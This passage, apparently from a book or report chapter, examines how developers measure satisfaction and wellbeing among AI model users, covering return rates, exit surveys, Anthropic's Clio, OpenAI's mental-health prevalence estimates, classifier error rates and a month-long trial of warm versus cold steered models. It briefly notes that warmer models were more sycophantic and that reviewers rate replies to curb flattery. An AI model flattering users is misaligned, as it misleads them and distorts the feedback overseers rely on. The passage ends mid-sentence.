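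Fixed weights also assume that an action means the same thing wherever it occurs. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above their ordinary results. In traditional search, a user who spends more than 30 seconds on a page has probably found something useful. When there is an overview above the results, the same 30 seconds on a page may mean that the overview left the question unanswered, or that it interested the user enough to read more.

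Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model interpret each action in light of the query, the overview and the page the user opened. The model classified each action as evidence for the overview, against it, or neither, and then predicted the user's rating from one to five. The true ratings came from a pop-up questionnaire that 5,400 users of a commercial search engine answered for 6,589 queries.

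On the 1,318 queries set aside for testing, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ratings, compared with 0.18 for a simple rule based on clicks and new queries, 0.29 for one based on reading time, and about 0.41 for the best conventional statistical models. Interpreting actions in context predicted ratings better than counting them, but it still accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the predictions were wrong by about one point on average.

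Users' behaviour helped predict their ratings beyond what the text alone could. In a version of the method without special training, hiding users' actions lowered the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.41 to 0.35 in the search engine's data, and from 0.41 to 0.29 in a laboratory study with 31 participants. However, each rating covers a single search, and the ratings come only from people who answered the pop-up.

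### Why people stop

Disengagement is harder to interpret than a click because it is the absence of an action. People may stop using an assistant because they no longer need it, the novelty has worn off, the answers were poor, or the experience was distressing. Two assistants can therefore have the same return rate for quite different reasons.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Came back within 30 days | 300 | 300 |
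| Left because the need was met | 500 | 100 |
| Left because the novelty wore off | 120 | 250 |
| Left because of poor answers | 70 | 300 |
| Left because of distress | 10 | 50 |

Assistants A and B both have a return rate of 30%. A developer who sees only that number can't tell that B lost 35% of its new users through poor answers or distress, while A lost 8%. The rate can also fall because an assistant improved. If A began to answer fully the first time and 50 more people had no reason to return, its rate would drop to 25%, though nobody would be worse off. The 300 who came back aren't necessarily well served either, since they may include people like Owen and Karl.

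In an exit survey, a developer asks people who have stopped using an assistant why they left, which the return rate doesn't show. But people's reasons for leaving also affect whether they answer. Suppose B's developer writes to all 700 people who left. Replies come from 20% of those whose need was met, 10% of those who were bored or got poor answers, and 2% of those who were distressed. The developer receives 76 answers, and one mentions distress. Distress therefore appears in 1.3% of the answers, although it was the reason for 7.1% of departures.

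The developer can reduce this problem with a follow-up that picks a small random group of people who didn't answer and tries hard to reach them. The developer can also ask what happened afterwards, such as whether the phone company released Nadia from her contract. The follow-up should include people who still use the assistant, because Owen wouldn't receive an exit survey during the two months he keeps coming back.

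### One session and a good review

Return visits and survey answers can lead to different conclusions about the same deployed assistant. AVA answers questions about policy and development from World Bank reports. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) followed its use from May to August 2025 and found that 73.4% of users had only one session. But 89% of the 118 users who gave their opinion in the final survey said they would recommend it to others in their field.

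Both could be true of a good tool that most people need only once, or of a tool that disappointed most people, who then ignored the survey. The researchers gave 2,212 people access, and 243 (11%) completed the final survey. This attrition appears to have been selective. About a third of the users whom the researchers could match to the initial survey had more than one session, compared with 26.6% of all users. People who answer surveys seem to have been keener on AVA from the beginning.

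AVA also changed during the study. Until 9 July, it could search only about 50 reports, and for much of that time it refused between 40% and 70% of questions. The researchers then expanded the collection to more than 4,000 reports, and refusals fell below 10%. Someone who tried AVA in May and left may have had a poor experience that an August user would not have had. One person told an interviewer what they would do if AVA kept answering "I don't know": "I'm just going to go and use Google." People who joined in the last days of August also had little time to come back. The figure would be more informative if users were split by the week they joined and each group had the same number of days to return.

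Karnatak and colleagues treat repeat use as a behavioural sign of satisfaction, and found that people who returned reported saving more time at work than people who didn't. By their regression estimates, though, both groups reported that AI tools saved them less time at the end of the study than at the start. On the lower of two estimates, the fall was about 0.9 hours a week for people who returned and 2.8 hours for people who used AVA once, and the difference was only weakly significant. People also chose whether to return, so those with the most use for such a tool would be over-represented among those who did.

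Access to AVA was random, which allows a fairer comparison. The researchers found no significant difference in time saved between people with access and people without. Many people with access barely used AVA, so a benefit to regular users could have been too diluted to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a return visit as proof of benefit.

### How long teenagers use ChatGPT

OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and less than 2% talk to it for more than three hours in a row, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω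 ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that over 80% of those with sessions above three hours had made at least one request related to learning.

An average can hide a small group of heavy users. If 95 teenagers use ChatGPT for 8 minutes a day and five use it for two hours, the average is under 14 minutes. The three-hour figure would also miss those five, and anyone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour at a time, four times a day. The significance of "less than 2%" also depends on whether it refers to a day, a week or several months, and on how many teenagers there are in total. For example, 2% of one million teenagers is 20,000.

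The figure on break reminders would be more persuasive with a comparison group. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August, shows the reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). After that much use, many conversations would end soon anyway. If 40% would have paused or ended in the same five minutes without a reminder, the reminder changed the outcome of fewer than one conversation in ten. OpenAI could measure this by withholding the reminder from a random group. It would also need to check how long the breaks lasted, since a teenager can end one chat and open another a minute later.

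A four-hour conversation counts toward the learning figure even if it includes only one question about fractions. The figure makes it less likely that the long sessions are all companionship, but it doesn't show how the teenagers spent most of that time.

Time alone also doesn't indicate whether a conversation is safe. On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all when its test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A teenager could have such a conversation in well under 15 minutes. Common Sense Media used only a little over a dozen accounts, and OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert.

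## How developers rate conversations themselves

A person or a program has to read a long conversation to find out whether it was about fractions or self-harm. The resulting developer rating, such as the label "signs of mania" or a score of four out of seven, can cover users who give no feedback and users who are satisfied. A reviewer who knows tenancy law might see that the advice Owen received is wrong weeks before he does.

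### From a definition to an estimate

The developer first defines the behaviour to be rated. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide to emotional reliance that distinguishes healthy use from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The developer can apply such a definition only to what people write, so a user who has stopped calling his friends will be counted only if he mentions it.

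The developer then draws a sample and decides whether to count messages, conversations or users. Suppose 990 of 1,000 users have one conversation a week and the other ten have thirty each. If only those ten show signs of reliance, and they do so in every conversation, the developer could truthfully report that 1% of users or 23% of conversations show signs of reliance.

Next, people or a language model label the sample. The model gets the definition as a written instruction, along with the conversation. Experts label some of the same conversations, and the developer checks how often the labels match. The developer then uses the share of the sample with the label as the estimate, ideally after correcting for the errors the experts found.

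OpenAI built a set of classifiers, EmoClassifiers, for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers ran them on real ChatGPT conversations and on conversations from volunteers in an experiment, and counted by conversation in both cases so that they could compare the results. They also examined the user's and the assistant's sides separately, which revealed a difference that a single label for "emotional conversation" would have hidden. A voice mode designed to be engaging showed emotional cues more often than a neutral one, but its users did not necessarily respond more emotionally. The researchers repeated analyses with a second version of the classifiers, which helps show whether a result depends on one set of definitions.

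### Clio

Labelling conversations on this scale raises a privacy problem. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to try to solve it, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then puts each answer in the group whose centre is nearest. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. Researchers see only the summaries and the counts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

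Anthropic relaxes these rules when it uses Clio to enforce its policies: it keeps small groups, skips the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. It found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although none of the individual conversations violated its policies.

Outside researchers dispute how well the system protects privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of the system. Anthropic considers such an attack too difficult in practice to be a serious risk.

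Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the right topic category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the judgments that matter most for finding harm are about how the assistant behaved and how the user felt. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 94% figure doesn't apply to these judgments, because the original tests didn't cover them.

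If a question requires Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find something to criticise in each, however small. Its descriptions also tend to assume the worst, partly because its instructions favour naming harm clearly. It may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option, and advises against using the group descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends classifiers with fixed categories for that purpose.

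Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups wrote their own questions and each applied them to about 250,000 conversations. Nobody could read those conversations, so badly worded questions were hard to catch. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. But WildChat's users use AI more casually than Claude's do, and some questions that worked there later gave misleading categories.

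One of the groups, at the University of Oxford, found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Some of this link may arise because Claude judged both from the same text, and a model that has just described an assistant as warm may be more likely to describe the user as happy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with times recorded in an earlier study, and found that they were correlated. Claude's ratings of users' feelings can't be checked this way, because there is no equivalent record of how the users felt.

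Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude scored conversations from 1 to 5 for concern, and the average score of each group correlated at 0.71 with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. Where the two disagreed, the researchers found false alarms about CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. However, the researchers treated Claude's score as the truth, so they would not have seen mistakes that Claude shared with the classifiers. A correlation between group averages is also weak evidence of agreement on single conversations, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a group.

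### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

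ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. These numbers can't simply be added because the groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the shares had not changed, the numbers would have been about 630,000 and 1.35 million. But OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods, and that later figures might not be comparable.

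### When errors outnumber cases

Small labelling errors can dominate an estimate this low. Suppose 500 of a million conversations (0.05%) show real signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. The table shows what happens if either the number of real cases or the false-positive rate doubles.

| | Real cases | Correct flags | False flags (approx.) | Share flagged |
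|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.14% |
| Real cases double | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.18% |
| False-positive rate doubles | 500 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.24% |

The share flagged starts at nearly three times the true share. It rises much more if the classifier gets slightly worse than if the number of people in trouble doubles. A test on 1,000 harmless conversations would hardly reveal the change in the classifier, because the expected number of false flags would only rise from one to two. Rewording a definition or switching to a new grading model could easily cause a change of that size.

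Experts can correct part of the error by reading some of the flagged conversations. If they read 200 of the first 1,400 and found 57 real cases, the developer could infer that about 400 of the flags were right. The 100 missed cases are much harder to find because they are scattered among 998,600 unflagged conversations. Experts who read 1,000 of those at random would find none about nine times in ten. Finding none wouldn't rule out that the classifier had missed as many as 3,000 cases.

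False flags matter more when developers count users rather than conversations, because each conversation is another chance to flag a user wrongly. Suppose a harmless conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of a false flag, and people have ten conversations a week. If the errors are independent, about 0.1% of harmless users will be flagged each week, which is two-thirds of OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent.

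OpenAI acknowledged that finding a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false positives, and compared this to testing for a rare disease. But it didn't give its detectors' sensitivity or false-positive rate, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for errors. The true shares could therefore be well below the published ones, or higher if the detectors miss many people who never say outright what is wrong.

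### How far clinicians agree

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 replies from ChatGPT's models and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI gave no agreement rate for judging whether a user shows signs of illness, which is what its weekly estimates depend on.

Some agreement happens by chance, and a common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

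kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 74% between two clinicians can mean moderate agreement beyond chance or very little, depending on how often they judge replies undesirable. If they each judge half of the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.48. If they each judge only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68%, and kappa falls to 0.19. The raw percentage is almost useless for rare labels, because two people who each flagged one conversation in a thousand at random would agree 99.8% of the time.

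OpenAI also uses language models to grade replies. On its mental health test, these graders rated 27% of replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 acceptable, compared with about 92% from the October version, so unacceptable replies fell by about 90%. OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65% in real traffic. Clinicians comparing the October version with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies.

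OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is probably one reason the improvement was larger on the test. If two equally good models each failed in one conversation in ten, independently of each other, then on a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's test was less extreme, and the clinicians' reviews and the real traffic also point to an improvement. But the test score is a poor guide to how large the improvement was, and OpenAI says that the error rates on the test don't represent ordinary use.

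### Grading errors by severity

An average can also hide a serious error among many trivial ones. To avoid this, Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, have staff grade each error of Adobe's assistant by severity, and they report each grade separately. They number the three levels of their earlier ranking from 0 to 2. Severity 0, the worst, is for errors that look right. Severity 1 is for errors that look wrong and that rephrasing can't fix, and severity 2 is for errors that look wrong but that rephrasing can fix.

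In this invented example, an update reduces the total number of errors in 1,000 answers but makes the assistant more dangerous.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Severity 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Severity 2 | 120 | 60 |
| All errors | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) |

A developer who watched only the bottom row would celebrate.

Staff found the grades hard to apply consistently. For example, whether an answer "looks wrong" depends on whether the user is a novice or an expert. Maharaj and colleagues therefore replaced the single judgment with a series of narrower questions and used a decision tree to derive the grade from the graders' answers. An invented example of such a question is whether the product's documentation contains the claim. When graders disagree, an expert decides.

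Adobe can't grade every answer, so the researchers chose a sample and weighted the answers in it to match the embeddings of the whole collection as closely as possible. With 450 answers chosen this way, they estimated the share of each grade as accurately as with 640 chosen at random.

A random sample of 640 would measure a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points, which is roughly enough for Adobe's goal of keeping severity 0 errors below 5%. It would be too small to measure the mental health emergencies OpenAI tracks, because at a rate of 0.07% the sample would usually contain none.

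The grades also describe how easily a user can notice an error, not how much damage it does. A convincing mistake about a menu's name would be severity 0, just like Owen's advice about rent. A developer who worries about harm would have to grade the consequences too.

### Contractors who read conversations

Non-specialists also review conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media article based on leaked documents and prompts, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. The contractors rate and criticise the replies to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that they first summarise what the user was trying to do, then score several versions of the reply from one to seven.

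These ratings can correct for some of what users' thumbs ratings miss, because a reviewer whose instructions discourage flattery has no reason to reward flattery aimed at someone else. But the reviewer has to guess what the user wanted. A reviewer without legal training may also find Owen's advice as convincing as he does. Maharaj and colleagues had the same problem at Adobe, where few people knew the product well enough to grade.

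The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations don't see usernames, and OpenAI first uses a program to remove personal information, though it admits that some gets through. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, they do see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes how the person has used it before and where they may live. The summary could help a reviewer notice that a user talks to the assistant every evening, but it also makes that user easier to recognise.

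Other companies use human reviewers too. Smith (2025) recounts in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contractors for Meta told Business Insider they saw users' real names, phone numbers and selfies. They also said that unredacted details were more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other clients. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see.

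Many users probably don't know that people may read their chats. IBTimes Australia reports that some had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversation confidential. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this, OpenAI didn't respond until after the story ran, when it pointed to a help page.

Consent also affects which conversations are sampled. On OpenAI's consumer plans, the setting that allows review is on by default. Anthropic told 404 Media that its reviewers see conversations only from users who have turned such a setting on. If people with the most private troubles are the least willing to share their conversations, reviewers will see too few of the ones that matter most.

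### What a transcript leaves out

Even a reviewer with unlimited time and perfect judgment would see only the text of a conversation. A lawyer could tell that the advice Owen got is wrong, but not whether he has stopped paying rent. Tamkin and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of Clio, which analyses conversations and can't show what people do afterwards.

Ratings are also tied to accounts, and one person may have several. If Karl opened a second account or moved to another company's assistant, activity on his old account would stop, and he would appear to have recovered.

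Even within one account, a rating often covers only one session. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that Clio doesn't analyse any particular person's behaviour when it is used for research. Each study in the pilot also drew its own random sample, and a study designed this way would miss Karl's decline.

OpenAI's weekly estimates have a similar gap because they don't show whether the same people are at risk each week. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning every week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people all year, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. A small group in lasting danger needs different help from a large number of people who each have one terrible week, and a developer can distinguish the two cases only by following the same accounts over time.

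## How ratings change over repeated sessions

Following the same people over time also tests the last premise in the argument for trusting ratings, that users would approve later of what they approve now. A rating trajectory is the course of one person's ratings, or a group's, over successive sessions. The simplest useful model of one is a straight line with scatter around it:

rating of person *i* at session *t* = personal level + personal slope × *t* + noise

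The personal level is the rating someone starts from. Some people give nearly everything 80 out of 100, and others rarely go above 50. The slope is how many points their ratings rise or fall each session. Noise is whatever affects one rating but not the next, such as a bad night's sleep or an unusually easy question. After 20 sessions, someone with a level of 70 and a slope of −0.5 would have an expected rating of 60, though noise could make any single rating 45 or 75.

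A straight line fitted to a user's ratings can hide when they changed. Karl's ratings fell from five stars to two over five weeks, and the line would look much the same whether they fell steadily or stayed high for three weeks and then dropped sharply.

### Why one person's ratings drift

Habituation means responding less to something as it is repeated. If an assistant opens every chat with a joke, users may be charmed on the first day but tired of it by the third week, even if the jokes are just as good.

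People's standards can also change. When Ruth began to learn bookkeeping, she couldn't tell a clear explanation of depreciation from a vague one. A year later she can, and she gives three stars to an answer she would once have given five. Her ratings have fallen because she has learned something, which was arguably the assistant's purpose. A developer can check for this by having the same people rate a fixed set of sample replies at the start and again later. Since the replies are the same, a fall in those ratings probably means that people's standards have risen.

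Regression to the mean can make ratings appear to change when nothing has. Suppose each user has a personal average rating, and these averages have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 15 points. Each rating also varies randomly around the user's own average, with a standard deviation of 15. People who give 80 in their first session tend to be generous raters who also had a good day. On average, their generosity accounts for half of the extra 20 points and the good day for the other half, so their next rating averages 70. People who start at 40 climb to 50 for the same reason. If a developer sends a tutorial to users whose first rating was around 40, their ratings will rise by about ten points even if nobody opens it. To measure the tutorial's effect, the developer can compare these users with similar low raters who were randomly chosen not to receive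 it.

### When the raters change

A group's average rating can also change because people join or leave. For example, if half of 100 users rate the assistant 80 and half rate it 40, the average is 60. If everyone's rating then falls by 5 points and 40 of the low raters leave, the average rises to about 68.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| High raters | 50 people at 80 | 50 people at 75 |
| Low raters | 50 people at 40 | 10 people at 35 |
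| Mean rating | 60 | 68.3 |

The mean rises by 8.3 points although every single user likes the assistant less.

The developer can avoid this mistake by comparing the same people at both times. The 60 users who stayed gave an average rating of 73.3 at first and 68.3 later. This 5-point fall matches the fall across all 100 users only because the opinions of those who left had dropped by the same amount. If the opinions of the 40 who left had dropped by 20 points before they went, the average fall across all 100 would be 11 points, but the comparison would still show 5. Comparing the same people removes the effect of a changing mix of users, but the result is still biased if people whose opinion held up are more likely to stay.

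As with surveys, weighting the answers corrects only for differences the developer has recorded between users who stayed and users who left. Getting ratings from the users who left, even late, therefore helps more.

New users can also shift an average. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and compared them with daily samples of all users' conversations. Users as a group wrote more complex messages and seemed to complete more of their tasks. Individuals hardly changed, so these trends were not mainly a result of people learning to use the assistant. The complexity of a typical person's messages rose by 6% to 10% and their task completion by 2% at most, while the changes in the whole population were about three times as large. Most of the difference came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier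 ones.

Differences between frequent and occasional users were larger still, about ten times the change within individuals. People who went on to use Copilot often were already different in their early conversations. Only heavy users have a fiftieth session, so a chart that compares all first sessions with all fiftieth sessions is comparing the full set of users with heavy users alone.

The completion figures are not very reliable, since two people who labelled the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them. Hicke and Tomlinson treat the completion label as a sign of how concrete the user's task was. But the same pattern holds for message complexity, which a program can measure without relying on human judgment.

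### A month with a warmer or colder AI

A randomised trial can deal with many of these problems, because researchers assign the assistants at random and can pay people to stay. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each of the 20 conversations, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was from 0 to 100.

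Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking meant showing a personality, joking, claiming feelings and experiences, confiding in the user and expressing interest in them. To control its strength precisely, they used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these partway through processing to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. They multiplied the vector by one of five values, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model, Llama-3.1-70B) to +1 (very warm and personal). In simulated tests, asking the AI to change its manner had little effect on strongly steered versions but easily overrode instructions written into a prompt.

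Researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or British policy, with an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and returned for a survey about a month later.

This table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
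|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The lead shrinks from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Good mood after a conversation | +2.5 | The benefit of warm versions fades |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rises by 1.9 a week overall, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Falls by 1.7 a week overall, faster with warmer versions |
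| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold versions. At those rates, the gap between them narrows by about 7 points from the first session to the twentieth. Slightly more than half of that comes from the rising ratings of the cold versions, so people getting bored with friendliness doesn't fully explain the result.

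Regression to the mean can't explain why ratings of the warm and cold versions converged, because the researchers didn't form the groups based on first ratings. Dropout can't plausibly explain it either. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91.2% stayed to the end, and this share didn't differ between the versions. For the true gap to have stayed at 11 points, those who left would have had to rate the warm versions over 80 points above the cold ones.

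The warm versions were still ahead after a month, but their lead had fallen from 11 points to 4. Initial ratings favored the same versions but overstated the lasting benefit nearly threefold. This matters to a developer weighing a friendlier manner against its drawbacks, because a smaller benefit justifies fewer of them.

Engagingness and attachment both peaked at a warmth multiplier of about +0.5, and very warm versions put people off. The researchers placed the median AI model released in 2025 at +0.28 on the same scale. Warmer versions were also more sycophantic in automated tests, so some of their early appeal may have come from flattery.

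The trial did not test whether people would stand by their earlier ratings. At session 20, participants rated only that day's conversation. Owen might have given his assistant high marks for 20 sessions in a row, then withdrawn them all when the eviction notice came. To find out, a developer would have to show people an old conversation and ask what they think of it now.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, which is how pleasant a person finds an experience, from wanting, which is how strongly the person seeks to continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may keep buying cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Karl gives the assistant fewer stars every week but spends longer with it every evening, so his wanting and liking seem to have separated.

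Kirk and colleagues looked at whether ratings for engagement fell as separation distress rose. They measured distress by asking people each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were over for the week. Distress rose while ratings of the warm versions of the AI fell. People also felt less understood over the weeks. The early excitement of a good friendship fades too, but the friends usually come to understand each other better.

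Distress rose mainly in the last week, so the weekly average makes the rise look more gradual than it was. For example, hypothetical weekly scores of 40, 40, 40 and 46.4 give a fitted slope of 1.92 points a week, the same as the average in the trial, even though the score changes only in the last week. The question about distress also meant something different on the final Friday, when the conversations were over for good. Some participants may have been sorry to lose a pleasant paid task, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study.

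Part of the finding holds despite this objection. People with warm versions reported more distress on average over the whole month, and the study ended for everyone, whichever version they had. A reaction to losing the AI can also reasonably be called attachment. But the evidence that warm AI makes parting harder is much stronger than the evidence that the longing builds up week by week.

The researchers also tested attachment through participants' behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% chose to do it. Those who did had reported more distress (65.6 points) than those who didn't (35.9).

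The goodbye rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for other versions. A goodbye may therefore express politeness or curiosity as well as attachment. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, with probabilities of about 44% and 28%. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the long or the short study, so some of that difference may come from who signs up for a month.

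### Emotional conversations and wellbeing

The gap between people's opinions of the AI and their behaviour was even clearer when comparing conversation topics than when comparing the AI's manner. In the first session, people who discussed emotional matters rated the AI 2.6 points more engaging and 3.9 points more likeable than people who discussed policy. Both advantages shrank during the month, and over the whole month the emotional group rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. Yet this group relied on it more, where reliance meant acting on its advice or wishing they could consult it between sessions. Their reliance was 7.2 points higher in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. A developer who saw only the falling ratings might expect these users to gradually stop using the AI.

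Kirk and colleagues used established questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after a month of conversations. Warm and cold versions of the assistant had practically the same effect on emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This interval rules out a large average benefit or harm, but not serious harm to a few people. Social health did not differ significantly either.

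People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation. The policy group seems to have improved by comparison, although the published estimate of 0.09 is almost at the bottom of its published interval, 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. This comparison is only suggestive because it again involves the two separately recruited studies. The most likely explanation is that emotional conversations with a general-purpose AI took up time that people could have spent better on something else.

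Memory of past conversations had no significant effect on ratings or wellbeing, although people clearly noticed whether the AI remembered them.

### How much one person's slope can show

Averages can hide people who differ, so the researchers also estimated a slope for each participant. This is much harder than estimating a slope for a group. The standard error of a slope, which is the typical size of the error in estimating it, depends on the noise and on how far apart the sessions are:

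standard error = noise ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the sessions from the middle one)

For sessions numbered 1 to 20, the mean session number is 10.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 665. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 15 points, an invented but plausible figure, the standard error of one person's estimated slope is 15 ÷ √665, or about 0.58 points per session. A true slope of −0.17 is less than a third that size, so it is too small to detect reliably in one person's ratings, and the estimate would be positive almost four times in ten.

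Averaging over a group largely cancels the errors in individual slopes. For 800 people, about the number who had the warm versions, the standard error of the average slope is 0.58 ÷ √800, or about 0.02. It would be somewhat larger if people's true slopes also differed, but an average of −0.17 would still be clearly distinguishable from zero.

If one person's ratings fell steadily by 0.17 points a session, it would take about 72 sessions for the fall to reach twice its standard error. A fall as steep as Karl's is much easier to detect. If he rates the assistant every evening for five weeks and his ratings drop from five stars (100 points) to two (25 points), they fall by about 2.2 points a session, nearly nine times the standard error. A developer can therefore detect a collapse in one user's ratings, but can only study gradual habituation in groups.

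### Four profiles of liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting each rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by combining daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting by weekly reports of sadness.

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rises | 45.2% (aligned engagement) | 13.8% (satiation) |
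| Liking falls | 23.0% (dependency) | 18.1% (aligned disengagement) |

The most striking result is that 23.0% of people wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. This pattern is called "dependency", which sounds like a diagnosis, but it is identified from two slopes per person, each of which may be mostly noise. The wanting slope is fitted to only four ratings. If the ratings had noise of 15 points, the slope's standard error would be 6.7 points a week, compared with an average rise of 1.9.

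The researchers' statistical model partly allows for this noise. It assumes that people's slopes vary around the group average and moves each person's estimate towards that average, more strongly when their ratings are less informative. This adjustment, called shrinkage, makes the estimates more accurate overall. But the researchers then classified people only by whether the shrunken slope was above or below zero, so a slope of +0.1 counts the same as one of +5.

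Shrinkage can reverse the sign of a person's estimated slope. Suppose the noise is 15 points, the average wanting slope is +1.9 a week, and true slopes vary between people with a standard deviation of 3. The model would give a person's own data a weight of one-sixth. Someone whose reported sadness fell by 5 points a week would get an estimated slope of about +0.8 and would count as wanting the AI more. The researchers checked the effect of slope size in their supplementary analyses, but the published percentages use only the sign.

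The percentages also give less support to a special dependency pattern than they seem to. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the two changes were independent, 28% of participants (0.411 × 0.682) would show both, but only 23.0% did. Liking and wanting moved together for most people, so 23.0% is not an estimate of how many were becoming dependent.

The comparison between versions is more informative, because noise affects every version. The researchers expressed it as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine:

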